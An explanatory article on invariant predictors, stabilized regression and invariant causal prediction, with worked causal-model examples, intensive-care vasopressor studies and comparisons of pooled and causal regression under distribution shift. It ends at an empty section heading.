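# Invariant predictors and stabilized regression as a route to out-of-distribution generalisation

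## What is an invariant predictor, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An invariant predictor is a variable, or a set of variables, whose relation to a response stays the same across the settings in which people collect data. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers look for such predictors because ordinary regression uses whatever relations its training data contain, including those that will not hold in another hospital, laboratory or decade. The subject lies between regression and causal inference, and most of its methods rest on the observation that a response tends to keep the same relation to its direct causes even when much else changes.

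In intensive care, for example, clinicians give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by constricting the blood vessels, to patients whose pressure is dangerously low. Those patients are also among the most likely to die, so a model that predicts death from hospital records will give weight to a vasopressor infusion. This works as long as clinicians keep prescribing the drug in the same way. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026) use this example to motivate their work in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They expect the drug's effect on blood pressure to be stable, but its correlation with death to shift with treatment policy.

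Both relations appear in data. *What matters during a hypotensive episode* (Lee, Kothari and colleagues, 2012) examined 3,163 intensive-care patients who each had one episode of low blood pressure. Vasopressors were associated with shorter episodes (odds ratio 0.29) and with more deaths in hospital (odds ratio 2.86). Treatment policy also varies widely. *Vasopressor use after noncardiac surgery* (Jammer, Martin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the share of surgical patients who received an infusion ranged from 0.7% to 12.5% across 228 hospitals, and differences in patients and operations did not explain the spread. In the study's main cohort, 12.5% of patients with an infusion died in hospital within 30 days, compared with 1.7% of the others. An infusion is unlikely to indicate the same degree of illness in a hospital that gives one to one in 8 patients as in a hospital that gives one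 to one in 140.

The link between vasopressin and death can also change over time within a single hospital. *Vasopressin versus norepinephrine in septic shock* (Russell, Wellman and Walley, 2018) compared matched patients on the two drugs at a hospital in Vancouver. Between 2001 and 2007, 60.8% of the vasopressin patients died within 28 days, against 46.2% of the norepinephrine patients. Between 2008 and 2012, after a large trial of the two drugs was published, the figures were 31.2% and 26.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. A change in prescribing may explain why the gap narrowed, though the later patients were also less ill.

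Even the stable half of the example is only partly constant. Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* that the direction of a drug's effect is constant, but its size varies with age, organ function and other illnesses. Clinicians also raise the dose as the pressure falls, so high doses and low pressures appear together in the records, and a model fitted to those records can predict that the drug lowers blood pressure. The direction of the effect stays fixed, but the association between dose and pressure in the raw data also depends on the ward's prescribing habits. In tests on three intensive-care databases, every purely data-driven model that Xu and colleagues tried lost more accuracy when the intensity of treatment shifted than when the patient population did.

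Features that record when and how often staff take measurements can have the same problem as treatments. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models on 7,762 patients from one hospital. These features improved the prediction of death for later patients of that hospital, but brought no clear benefit at 204 others. Summaries of how the patients' physiology had developed helped both at the original hospital and at the others. When Pike trained on the other hospitals instead, the measurement features also improved prediction at the single hospital, so a predictor's failure to transfer can be partly due to narrow training data.

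### Environments and pooled regression

An environment is a setting in which people collect data, such as a hospital, an experiment or a time period, with its own joint distribution of the predictors $X$ and the response $Y$. Training environments supply the data used to fit a model, and a test environment is one where the model is later used. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the example of data from ten countries, where the environments of interest might be all the countries in the world. Out-of-distribution error is the prediction error in an environment whose distribution differs from those of the training environments.

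Pooled regression is the usual way to handle such data: a single regression on the rows of all training environments together, using every predictor and ignoring which environment each row came from. It looks for the function $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e} n_e\, \mathbb{E}\big[(Y_e - f(X_e))^2\big],$$

where $n_e$ is the number of rows from environment $e$ and $n$ is their total. Within any one environment the best possible $f$ is the conditional mean, the average of $Y$ at given values of the predictors. As Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, note, that function generally changes from one environment to the next. The pooled fit is then a compromise between the training environments, with no guarantee for a new one.

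Any such guarantee has to come from an assumption about what the old and new environments share. The one that Pfister and colleagues make is that some set $S$ of predictors satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}(Y_e \mid X_e^S = x) = \mathbb{E}(Y_h \mid X_h^S = x)$$

for every value $x$ and every pair of environments $e$ and $h$, seen or unseen. A set with this property is an invariant set. The assumption would be hard to defend if nothing were known about how environments come to differ, and this is where causal models enter.

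### A small causal graph

A structural causal model is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The following one comes, slightly cut down, from Pfister and colleagues:

$$X_1 := \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_2 := Y + I + \varepsilon_2.$$

The three noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1 and a normal distribution. The symbol := means that the left side takes its value from the right side, and not the other way round. An arrow from each cause to its effect turns the equations into a graph:

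$$X_1 \rightarrow Y \rightarrow X_2 \leftarrow I.$$

Here $Y$ has one parent (direct cause), $X_1$, and one child, $X_2$. The unobserved variable $I$ stands for whatever differs between environments and takes a constant value $c$ within each environment.

An intervention changes the equations of one or more variables and leaves the other equations as they were. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) considers several kinds. A do-intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, a noise intervention rescales its noise term, and a shift intervention adds an amount to the variable, as $I$ does to $X_2$ above. An intervention doesn't have to be deliberate, so a new prescribing guideline or a different brand of monitor can count as one.

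The Markov blanket of $Y$ is the smallest set of predictors that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about $Y$. It consists of the parents of $Y$, its children and the other parents of those children. Among the measured variables here, it is $X_1$ and $X_2$. If $I$ were measured, it would belong too, because subtracting it from $X_2$ gives a less noisy measure of $Y$. A hidden confounder is an unmeasured variable that affects both a predictor and the response. The example has none, but in intensive care the severity of a patient's illness affects both the infusion and the risk of death, and the records capture it only in part.

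D-separation is a rule for reading independence off such a graph. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. If the path runs through a middle variable ($A \rightarrow M \rightarrow B$) or a common cause ($A \leftarrow M \rightarrow B$), conditioning on $M$ blocks it. If two arrows meet at $M$ ($A \rightarrow M \leftarrow B$), $M$ is a "collider", and the path is blocked unless we condition on $M$ or on something that $M$ affects. For example, the rolls of two dice are independent, but once we know their total, one roll determines the other. If every path between two variables is blocked when we condition on a set $S$, then $S$ d-separates them, and they are independent given $S$.

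### Why the parents form an invariant set

Suppose that environments differ only through interventions on variables other than $Y$. Then in every environment

$$Y_e = f(\text{parents of } Y,\ \varepsilon_Y),$$

with the same function $f$ and the same noise distribution, and with noise that is independent of the parents. Fix the parents at some value $x$. What remains random is $f(x, \varepsilon_Y)$, and nothing in that expression depends on $e$. The distribution of $Y$ given its parents is therefore the same everywhere, however violently the parents themselves have moved. Bühlmann calls the proof trivial, and it is; the work is all in the assumptions.

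D-separation gives the same result for an intervention variable that points at anything except $Y$. Conditioning on the parents of $Y$ blocks every path from the intervention variable that enters $Y$ through a parent. A path that enters through a child must contain a collider downstream of $Y$, because its arrows lead away from both ends. That path is also blocked, because neither the collider nor its descendants can be parents of $Y$ in a graph without cycles.

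Adding a child spoils this. In the small graph, an environment in which $I = c$ has

$$\mathbb{E}(Y \mid X_1 = x_1, X_2 = x_2) = \frac{x_1 + x_2 - c}{2}.$$

A regression trained where $c = 0$ predicts $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. In an environment where $c = 4$, the shift raises every prediction by 2, and the expected squared error is 4.5. A regression on $X_1$ alone has an expected squared error of 1 in both environments. Where $c$ stays at 0, however, including the child $X_2$ reduces the error from 1 to 0.5.

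Leaving out a parent causes a similar problem. If $Y$ has a second parent $W$, so that $Y := X_1 + W + \varepsilon_Y$, then regressing on $X_1$ alone gives the conditional mean $x_1 + \mathbb{E}(W \mid X_1 = x_1)$. Any intervention that changes the average of $W$, or its relation to $X_1$, changes the second term. Peters and colleagues show with an example that indirect causes are not a safe substitute for parents, because an intervention can act on a variable between the indirect cause and the response.

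A hidden confounder breaks the argument even when the analyst has every measured parent. Let an unmeasured $H$, with mean 0 and variance 1, enter both equations, and let the environment shift the parent by $c$:

$$X_1 := H + c + \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The conditional mean of $Y$ given $X_1 = x_1$ is now $x_1 + (x_1 - c)/2$, which depends on the environment. The causal effect of $X_1$ is still 1 in every environment, but a plain regression on $X_1$ no longer recovers it. Peters and colleagues mostly assume that there are no such confounders and no interventions on $Y$ itself.

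Invariance has a stronger and a weaker definition. Peters and colleagues require the whole conditional distribution of $Y$ to stay the same across environments. Pfister and colleagues require only the conditional mean to stay the same, and call a set of predictors with this property "generalizable". If the second parent $W$ is independent of $X_1$ and has mean zero in every environment, but has variance 1 in one environment and 9 in another, then the mean of $Y$ given $X_1$ is $x_1$ in both, while the variance around it is 2 in the first and 10 in the second. So $X_1$ alone is invariant only in the weaker sense. Pfister and colleagues say that a regression on a generalizable set should perform similarly in all environments, but their definition does not guarantee this, because an equal conditional mean rules out systematic error but still allows the variance around it to grow.

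### From autonomy to invariant prediction

Economists had the idea of invariance long before machine-learning researchers used it. Ragnar Frisch called it "autonomy", which *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* paraphrases as a parameter staying invariant when other things change. Trygve Haavelmo took up the term in 1944 and illustrated it with a car. Testing the car on a flat, dry road can reveal a very accurate relation between throttle pressure and top speed, but that relation may fail as soon as any part of the car changes, whereas the laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold. Haavelmo treated autonomy as a matter of degree, with a relation being more autonomous if it survives a wider range of changes. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) similarly notes that invariance always refers to a particular set of changes.

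Writers on causal models often use "modularity" for the property that replacing one equation leaves the others intact. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) turns this property into a definition, in which a set of variables causes $Y$ if and only if the distribution of $Y$ given that set stays the same under every intervention except those on $Y$. Strictly, the definition has to mean the smallest such set, since adding an irrelevant variable would not break the invariance.

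For most of this history, the inference ran from causes to invariance. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, in work whose journal version appeared in 2016, reversed it by looking for sets of predictors that are invariant across the observed environments and using them to infer the causes. Economists had already used invariance to judge the direction of a causal relation, as the Swedish statistician Herman Wold remarked in a reply to Haavelmo in the *Study week* volume. Wold credited a first attempt to Holbrook Working in 1934. Bühlmann's claim that nobody had considered the reverse direction before the 2016 work is therefore a little too strong. He suggests the reason may be that invariance is much easier to detect in today's large data sets. The 2016 work added a statistical test for whole sets of predictors, with a bound on the probability of naming a false cause.

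### Finding causes and predicting elsewhere

Later work has two aims, which sometimes require different predictors. One is to find the causes of a response, as when a biologist wants to know which genes to knock out. The other is to predict well in a new environment, where a variable can be useful without being a cause. For example, suppose we add to the small graph a second child, $X_3 := Y + \varepsilon_3$, whose assignment is the same in every environment. The mean of $Y$ given $X_1$ and $X_3$ is then $(x_1 + x_3)/2$ in every environment, and the expected squared error is 0.5, half the error from using $X_1$ alone. $X_3$ should therefore be used for prediction, although the biologist should exclude it from the list of causes.

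How far the forecaster can rely on $X_3$ depends on how the new environments may differ from the old ones. Bühlmann considers linear models and the class of all environments, however extreme, that leave the equation and noise of $Y$ unchanged. Within that class, the causal coefficients have the smallest worst-case squared error. The two aims then coincide, and the forecaster must drop $X_3$ because some environment in the class will intervene on it. If the changes are more limited, some children of $Y$ can stay in the regression, and Pfister and colleagues call the set of predictors that includes them the "stable blanket".

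## When does pooled regression fail in a new environment, and when is it still the better choice?

The model with one parent and one child is small enough to work out exactly what pooled regression loses in a changed environment and what it gains in a familiar one. Pfister and colleagues use it for this comparison. As before, $Y := X_1 + \varepsilon_Y$ and $X_2 := Y + I + \varepsilon_2$, all noise variances are 1, and $I$ is fixed within an environment. Suppose that the training data come from several environments of equal size, and that the values of $I$ in them average to zero and have variance $V$. (If they average to some other number, an intercept absorbs it, and the shifts below count from that number.)

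In the pooled data $X_1$ has variance 1, $X_2$ has variance $3+V$, and their covariance is 1. The covariance with $Y$ is 1 for $X_1$ and 2 for $X_2$. The least-squares coefficients $b_1$ and $b_2$ therefore solve

$$b_1 + b_2 = 1, \qquad b_1 + (3+V)\,b_2 = 2,$$

and subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$b_1 = \frac{1+V}{2+V}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{1}{2+V}.$$

$X_2$ is in effect a noisy copy of $Y$. In the pooled data, its noise includes the differences between environments as well as $\varepsilon_2$, so pooled regression gives $X_2$ less weight the more the environments differ.

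Now apply these coefficients in a new environment where $I = c$. Because $b_1 + b_2 = 1$, the variable $X_1$ cancels out of the prediction error, which is

$$Y - b_1X_1 - b_2X_2 = (1-b_2)\,\varepsilon_Y - b_2\,\varepsilon_2 - b_2\,c.$$

Its expected square is

$$R(c) = \frac{(1+V)^2 + 1 + c^2}{(2+V)^2}.$$

The regression on $X_1$ alone still has an error of 1 for every $c$.

With two training environments, at $I = +1$ and $I = -1$, $V = 1$. The pooled coefficients are 2/3 and 1/3, and the error is $5/9 + c^2/9$. This is 0.56 in an environment with no shift and 0.67 in either training environment, so pooling is clearly better in these environments. The two regressions tie at $|c| = 2$. At $c = 10$ the pooled error is about 11.7, nearly all of it because the predictions are too high by 10/3 on average. The training data give only weak evidence of this problem, since the pooled predictions are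 too high by 1/3 on average in one environment and too low by 1/3 in the other.

### The crossing point

Setting $R(c) = 1$ gives the shift at which the two regressions tie for any $V$:

$$|c| = \sqrt{2+2V}.$$

Pooled regression has a smaller error than regression on the parent below this point and a larger error above it. More varied training data therefore make pooling safer.

| Variance of training shifts, $V$ | Pooled weight on $X_2$ | Pooled error at $c=0$ | Pooled error at $c=10$ | Crossing point |
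|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 11.7 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 14.2 |

The benefit and the danger of pooling shrink together. With $V = 100$, the pooled fit is almost the same as the regression on $X_1$, so the choice between them matters little.

The crossing point falls from 2 standard deviations of the training shifts when $V = 1$ towards 1.4 as $V$ grows, so pooled regression is better over a narrower range relative to those shifts. But its error beyond the crossing point is much lower when $V$ is large. For a test shift of ten training standard deviations, the pooled error is 11.7 when $V = 1$ and 1.9 when $V = 100$.

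Only $c^2$ enters the formula, so the comparison extends to a population of new environments. Pooling has the smaller average error when the mean squared shift in that population is below $2+2V$. If new environments are spread as widely as the training environments, around the same centre, the mean squared shift is $V$, which is always below $2+2V$. Pooling then has the smaller average error, $(1+V)/(2+V)$.

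An average can hide a few very bad cases. With $V = 1$, suppose one of 25 new hospitals has a shift of 10 and the others have none. The mean squared shift is 4, so the two regressions have the same average error. The pooled model is somewhat better in the 24 hospitals without a shift, but in the shifted one its error is more than eleven times that of the other model. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the predictions are for.

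Pfister and colleagues conclude that enforcing stability helps when the training environments contain weaker interventions than the test environment. They simulated this by drawing training shifts uniformly between −1 and 1 and test shifts between −10 and 10. In the two-predictor model, a training variance of 1/3 and test shifts of that size would give pooled regression an average error of about 6.6, compared with 1 for the regression on the parent. Such simulations can show that a method works under large shifts, but not how often shifts that large occur.

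### Strong interventions and pooled least squares

The falling weight on $X_2$ is an instance of a more general result. For any linear structural causal model without cycles, Pfister and colleagues derive the pooled coefficients as the causal coefficients plus a correction:

$$\beta^{\text{pooled}} = \beta_{PA} + \big((\mathrm{Id}-B_X)^\top - \beta_{PA}\beta_{CH}^\top\big)\,D^{-1}\beta_{CH}\;\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{1+\sigma_Y^2\,\beta_{CH}^\top D^{-1}\beta_{CH}}.$$

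Here $\beta_{PA}$ holds the coefficients of the parents in the equation for $Y$, and $\beta_{CH}$ holds the coefficients of $Y$ in its children's equations. $B_X$ contains the predictors' effects on each other, $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix, $\sigma_Y^2$ is the noise variance of $Y$, and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the predictors' noise variances. If $Y$ has no children, the correction is zero and pooled regression recovers the causal coefficients. Otherwise each child's contribution to the correction is inversely proportional to its noise variance. Shifts that differ between environments add to that variance, so they reduce the child's contribution. In the two-predictor model the entry of $D$ for $X_2$ is $1+V$, and the formula gives the coefficients found above.

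Their Corollary 3.7 covers the limit of arbitrarily strong interventions. It assumes two training environments, interventions that each act directly on one variable other than $Y$, and effects that do not cancel out. The interventions are random shifts with mean zero. As their variance grows without bound, the pooled coefficient of every predictor outside the stable blanket goes to zero. Collecting more observations from the same environments does not have this effect, because it does not make the interventions stronger.

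The corollary is slightly too broad as stated. Suppose that $Y$ and $X_2$ have a common child $Z := Y + X_2 + \varepsilon_Z$, where $\varepsilon_Z$ also has variance 1. $Z$ descends from a shifted child, so it lies outside the stable blanket. But $Z - X_2$ equals $Y + \varepsilon_Z$, which contains no shift. As the training shifts grow stronger, pooled regression approaches $(X_1 + Z - X_2)/2$, so the weights on $Z$ and $X_2$ do not vanish. This limiting fit has an error of 0.5 in every environment, which is better than the corollary implies. The corollary holds when every child outside the stable blanket receives its own shift.

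The variation also has to affect the right variables. If the training environments differ only in the distribution of $X_1$, the pooled coefficients stay at 1/2 and 1/2 however large those differences are, because the relation of $Y$ to the two predictors is the same in all environments. A later shift of $X_2$ harms prediction as much as if all the training data had come from one environment. Similarly, data from hospitals with very different patients but identical prescribing rules would give little protection against a change in those rules.

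### When the slope changes

Environments can also differ in how strongly a child responds to $Y$. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, study a child $Z_k = \gamma_k Y_k + \eta_k$ whose coefficient $\gamma_k$ is drawn at random for each environment $k$. If these coefficients have mean zero, pooled regression is never better on average over new environments than regression on the invariant set, even when the new environments come from the same source as the old ones. This differs from the result for shifts because $Z$ now has no relation to $Y$ on average across environments, so any weight that pooling gives it reflects only the few coefficients seen in training. If the mean is not zero, the child carries usable information, and the proof shows an advantage for the invariant set only when the coefficients vary enough between environments.

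An experiment on gene-deletion data in the same paper shows that how well pooled regression performs depends on which variable changes. For each target gene, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues chose ten predictor genes, held out one experiment in which biologists had deleted one of the ten, and predicted the target's activity in that experiment. Pooled regression did well in the 39 problems where the deleted gene was a cause of the target. It did badly in the 269 problems where the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the target but not a cause, and there even predicting the target's average worked comparatively well. A set of predictors chosen for invariance gave reasonable results in both groups.

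On another benchmark, the School data, their method performed the same as pooling. They suspect this is because the environments in the data differ too little. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, also note that invariance-based methods often show no advantage over ordinary training on the pooled data.

### What the worst-case guarantee covers

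The main theoretical argument for using the parents is a minimax result, meaning that it concerns the predictor whose largest error is as small as possible. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove it for any invariant set $S$, in the stricter sense that the whole distribution of $Y$ given $X^S$ stays fixed. They assume a linear relation with independent noise and consider every test distribution, apart from a technical condition on densities, that preserves this conditional distribution. Over that class, the regression on $X^S$ attains the smallest possible worst-case squared error:

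$$\beta^S \in \arg\min_{\beta}\ \sup_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y - \beta^\top X)^2\big].$$

If the interventions can affect anything except $Y$, the parents are such a set, and the minimax coefficients are the causal ones.

In the proof, an adversary picks the test distribution after seeing the predictor. Let $f$ be any rival that also uses variables outside $S$, and let $Q$ be any distribution in the class. The adversary keeps the joint distribution of $X^S$ and $Y$ from $Q$ but makes all other predictors independent of them. The new distribution is still in the class because the relation between $X^S$ and $Y$ has not changed. The other predictors now carry no information about $Y$, so $f$ cannot have a smaller error than the conditional mean of $Y$ given $X^S$, whose error is the same as under $Q$. This holds for every $Q$ in the class, so the worst-case error of $f$ is at least as large as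 that of the regression on $X^S$.

In the two-predictor model, the adversary can increase the pooled error without giving $X_2$ an extreme value. If they start from an environment with $c = 0$ and replace $X_2$ with an independent variable that has the same mean and variance, the pooled coefficients 2/3 and 1/3 give an error of 13/9, or about 1.44, while the error of the regression on $X_1$ stays at 1. If the adversary can also shift $X_2$ by any amount, the pooled error has no upper limit.

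The worst-case criterion ranks predictors only by their largest error over the whole class of environments. In an environment with $c = 1$, the pooled error is 0.67 and the causal error is 1, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the causal coefficients there. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019) note in *Anchor regression* that, on the training distribution, the causal coefficients never have a smaller expected squared error than least squares and may have a much larger one. They add that real perturbations are "seldom arbitrarily large".

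The theorem also applies to the empty set, which is invariant in the example as long as nothing shifts $X_1$, because the distribution of $Y$ is then the same in every environment. The corresponding minimax predictor is the constant zero, with an error of 2. It is optimal in the worst case over environments where every link between the predictors and $Y$ may be cut, a much larger class of changes than we have reason to expect. The relevance of the guarantee therefore depends on whether the class of environments it covers is realistic.

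If we limit the shifts, the minimax solution changes. Suppose that $|c|$ can be at most $C$ and that nothing else varies. The linear predictor with the smallest worst-case error then has the coefficients

$$b_1 = \frac{1+C^2}{2+C^2}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{1}{2+C^2}.$$

These are the pooled coefficients with $V$ replaced by $C^2$. So pooled regression on the environments at $+1$ and $-1$ is minimax for all shifts between $-1$ and $1$, and the minimax coefficients approach the causal ones as $C$ goes to infinity. Kostin and colleagues give the general formula for linear models with shifted predictors, where the best coefficients also depend on the assumed bound.

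Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, extend the minimax result to nonlinear models with hidden confounders, but stress that the causal function need not be optimal when interventions are bounded. Much later work, such as anchor regression, has looked for solutions between the pooled and the causal coefficients. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, define a series of increasingly broad classes of shifts that starts from pooled least squares. All of these methods require a judgement about how far new environments may differ from the old ones, which cannot be made from the training data alone.

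## How does invariant causal prediction find the causes of a response?

The calculations so far assumed we know the causal graph. An analyst usually has only a table of data with an environment label for each row, and does not know which predictors are parents of the response and which are its children. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues introduced, looks for the parents by testing which sets of predictors are invariant.

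For linear models, the method assumes that some vector of coefficients $\beta^*$ satisfies, in every training environment $e$,

$$Y_e = \mu + X_e\beta^* + \varepsilon_e, \qquad \varepsilon_e \sim F, \qquad \varepsilon_e \text{ independent of } X_e^{S^*},$$

where $S^*$ is the set of predictors with non-zero coefficients. The intercept $\mu$, the coefficients and the noise distribution $F$ are the same in all environments, while the distribution of the predictors can change in any way. Nothing in the assumption mentions causes. The parents of $Y$ satisfy it if the equation for $Y$ is linear, no hidden confounder is present and no environment intervenes on $Y$, but other sets may satisfy it too. If there is only one environment and the data are jointly normal, every set does.

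For each set $S$ of predictors, the null hypothesis $H_{0,S}$ is that the assumption holds with $S$ in place of $S^*$. If $H_{0,S}$ is true, regressing $Y$ on $X^S$ separately in each environment would, with unlimited data, give the same coefficients and the same residual distribution in every environment, with residuals independent of $X^S$.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Test $H_{0,S}$ at level $\alpha$ for every subset $S$ of the predictors, including the empty set.
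2. Keep ("accept") each set that the test does not reject.
3. Output $\hat S$, the predictors that belong to every accepted set. If the test rejects all sets, $\hat S$ is empty.

The graph $X_1 \rightarrow Y \rightarrow X_2$ shows why the third step takes an intersection. Suppose the first environment has no shifts, and the second adds $a$ to $X_1$ and $c$ to $X_2$.

| Set | Mean of $Y$ given the set, second environment | Invariant? |
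|---|---|---|
| Empty | $a$ | only if $a = 0$ |
| $\{X_1\}$ | $x_1$ | always |
| $\{X_2\}$ | $(2x_2 + a - 2c)/3$ | only if $a = 2c$ |
| $\{X_1, X_2\}$ | $(x_1 + x_2 - c)/2$ | only if $c = 0$ |

If both variables shift, $\{X_1\}$ is the only invariant set (unless $a = 2c$), and the method returns the true parent. If only the parent shifts, $\{X_1, X_2\}$ is also invariant, but intersecting the two sets removes the child. If only the child shifts, the empty set is invariant and the method returns no cause. The method therefore needs some change upstream of the response to find a cause, but it can exclude a child that never shifted.

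### Two tests of invariance

Peters and colleagues give two tests, both of which check for differences in the regression coefficients or the residual variance. These tests are slightly weaker than $H_{0,S}$ requires, because noise distributions with equal variances but different shapes would pass.

One is the Chow test, from 1960. For each environment $e$, the analyst fits least squares to the rows of all the other environments, predicts the $n_e$ responses in $e$ and collects the prediction errors in a vector $D$. The test statistic compares the size of these errors with what noise alone would produce:

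$$T_e = \frac{1}{n_e\,\hat\sigma^2}\; D^\top V^{-1} D.$$

Here $\hat\sigma^2$ is the noise variance estimated from the $m$ rows outside $e$, and the matrix $V$ accounts for noise in the new responses and uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. If the coefficients and the noise variance are the same in every environment and the noise is normal, $T_e$ follows an F distribution with $n_e$ and $m - |S| - 1$ degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value. The test rejects $S$ if the p-value for any environment is below $\alpha$ divided by the number of environments.

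The other test is faster. It fits one regression on $X^S$ to the pooled data and compares the residuals in each environment with those in the rest, using a t-test for their means and an F-test for their variances. The p-value for $S$ is twice the smaller of the two tests' p-values, after a correction for the number of environments. The test is approximate because it ignores the uncertainty in the estimated coefficients, but it extends easily to logistic and nonlinear regression.

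The residual test can also miss a large change. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, give an example in which the slope of $Y$ on a single predictor is 1 in the first 100 observations and −1 in the next 100. The pooled slope is about 0, so the residuals have mean 0 and variance 2 in both halves, and the test finds no difference. The Chow test compares predictions across the two halves and would detect the reversal.

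### Why false causes are rare

Suppose that the true set $S^*$ passes its own test. It is then one of the sets in the intersection, so $\hat S$ cannot contain any variable outside $S^*$. A valid test rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$, and therefore

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \;\ge\; P(H_{0,S^*} \text{ not rejected}) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha.$$

With $p$ predictors there are $2^p$ sets to test, but the guarantee needs no multiple-testing correction, because the method can return a false cause only if it wrongly rejects $S^*$. Wrongly accepting any other set can only remove variables from the output. The guarantee also holds when the environments differ too little to identify the parents, in which case the method returns fewer of them or none.

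The method also uses the accepted sets to build confidence intervals for the coefficients. For each accepted set, it computes the usual $1-\alpha$ confidence region from the pooled data, with the coefficients of predictors outside the set fixed at zero, and then takes the union of these regions. The union can miss $\beta^*$ only if the test rejects $S^*$ or the region for $S^*$ misses $\beta^*$. Each has probability at most $\alpha$, so the union covers $\beta^*$ with probability at least $1-2\alpha$. If a predictor is absent from at least one accepted set, its interval includes zero.

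Peters and colleagues applied the method to data on 4,739 American high-school pupils, asking what causes a pupil to earn a bachelor's degree. They made two environments by splitting the pupils at the median distance to the nearest four-year college, which was 10 miles. The test accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 possible sets of predictors. Only two variables had intervals that excluded zero. A higher achievement-test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a degree lowered it. This split requires that distance has no direct effect on whether a pupil earns a degree. A long journey could well put some pupils off, but if that effect were strong, the test should have rejected every set.

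### Disjoint sets and empty outputs

The output can be empty even when the data clearly show that the response has a cause. Take a chain in which the environment shifts an indirect cause $X_0$:

$$X_0 := c + \varepsilon_0, \qquad X_1 := X_0 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + \varepsilon_Y.$$

All noise variances are 1. The mean of $Y$ is $c$, so the empty set is not invariant. In every environment, $Y$ has mean $x$ and variance 1 given $X_1 = x$, and mean $x$ and variance 2 given $X_0 = x$. The sets $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_0\}$ are therefore both invariant, and since they share no member, the intersection is empty. More data from the same environments would not help, but a new environment that adds $d$ to $X_1$ itself would, because the mean of $Y$ given $X_0 = x$ becomes $x + d$ there. With enough data the test then rejects $\{X_0\}$, and every remaining set contains $X_1$.

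Each accepted set contains $X_0$ or $X_1$, so the list of accepted sets is more informative here than their intersection. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) use this idea in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* to report "defining sets". A defining set shares at least one member with every accepted set, and none of its proper subsets does. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, it contains at least one parent.

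In United Nations data on fertility rates, with nine predictors and the continents as environments, invariant causal prediction accepted three sets of predictors. One contained only the mortality rate of children under five. The other two contained the infant mortality rate and several economic or social variables, but not under-five mortality. The intersection of the three sets was empty, but each contained either infant or under-five mortality, so these two variables formed a defining set. This implies that at least one of them affects fertility, though the data are not enough to determine which.

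Other methods extract more information from the same tests. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) takes the union of all minimal invariant sets, which are those that contain no smaller invariant set. With perfect tests, this union contains every variable that invariant causal prediction would name, and all its members are ancestors (direct or indirect causes) of $Y$. In the chain, the union is $\{X_0, X_1\}$. *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (2024) derives lower bounds on the number of true causes in any chosen group of variables. In one simulated data set, the original method named a single variable, while the bounds showed, at the same error level, that a particular group of four variables contained at least three causes.

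### Which interventions reveal all the parents

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, gives two conditions on the environments under which the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all parents of $Y$ and none of its descendants. The intersection of these sets is then the set of parents. The chain above does not meet the conditions, because $\{X_0\}$ is invariant but does not contain the parent of $Y$.

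Peters and colleagues prove that any of the following is enough to identify all parents in a linear model with normal noise, given one environment without interventions:

- for each predictor, an environment that sets this predictor alone to a value other than its usual mean;
- for each predictor, an environment that changes the variance of its noise or adds a shift to it;
- a single further environment that rescales or shifts the noise of all predictors at once, by random amounts.

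The words "other than its usual mean" matter. Suppose that $Y := X_1 + W + \varepsilon_Y$ and $W := -X_1 + \varepsilon_W$, where $X_1$ and $\varepsilon_W$ have the same distribution with mean zero. The direct effect of $X_1$ on $Y$ and its effect through $W$ cancel. Setting either $X_1$ or $W$ alone to 0 leaves the distribution of $Y$ unchanged, so the empty set is invariant and the method finds neither parent despite an intervention on each.

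Such cancellations are rare, and without them much less may suffice. If every other parent directly affects one particular parent, a single intervention on that parent generally reveals them all. For example, let $W$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$X_1 := W + d + \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + W + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where only $d$ differs between environments. The mean of $Y$ is $d$ overall, $2w + d$ given $W = w$, and $x + (x-d)/2$ given $X_1 = x$. All three depend on $d$, so only the full set $\{X_1, W\}$ is invariant, and the output contains both parents although nothing intervened on $W$. Intervening on a child of $Y$, by contrast, can only rule that child out.

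With unlimited data, adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes the method identifies, and merging environments can only shrink it. But merging gives each test more data, so the best grouping is not obvious when data are limited.

### When the assumptions fail

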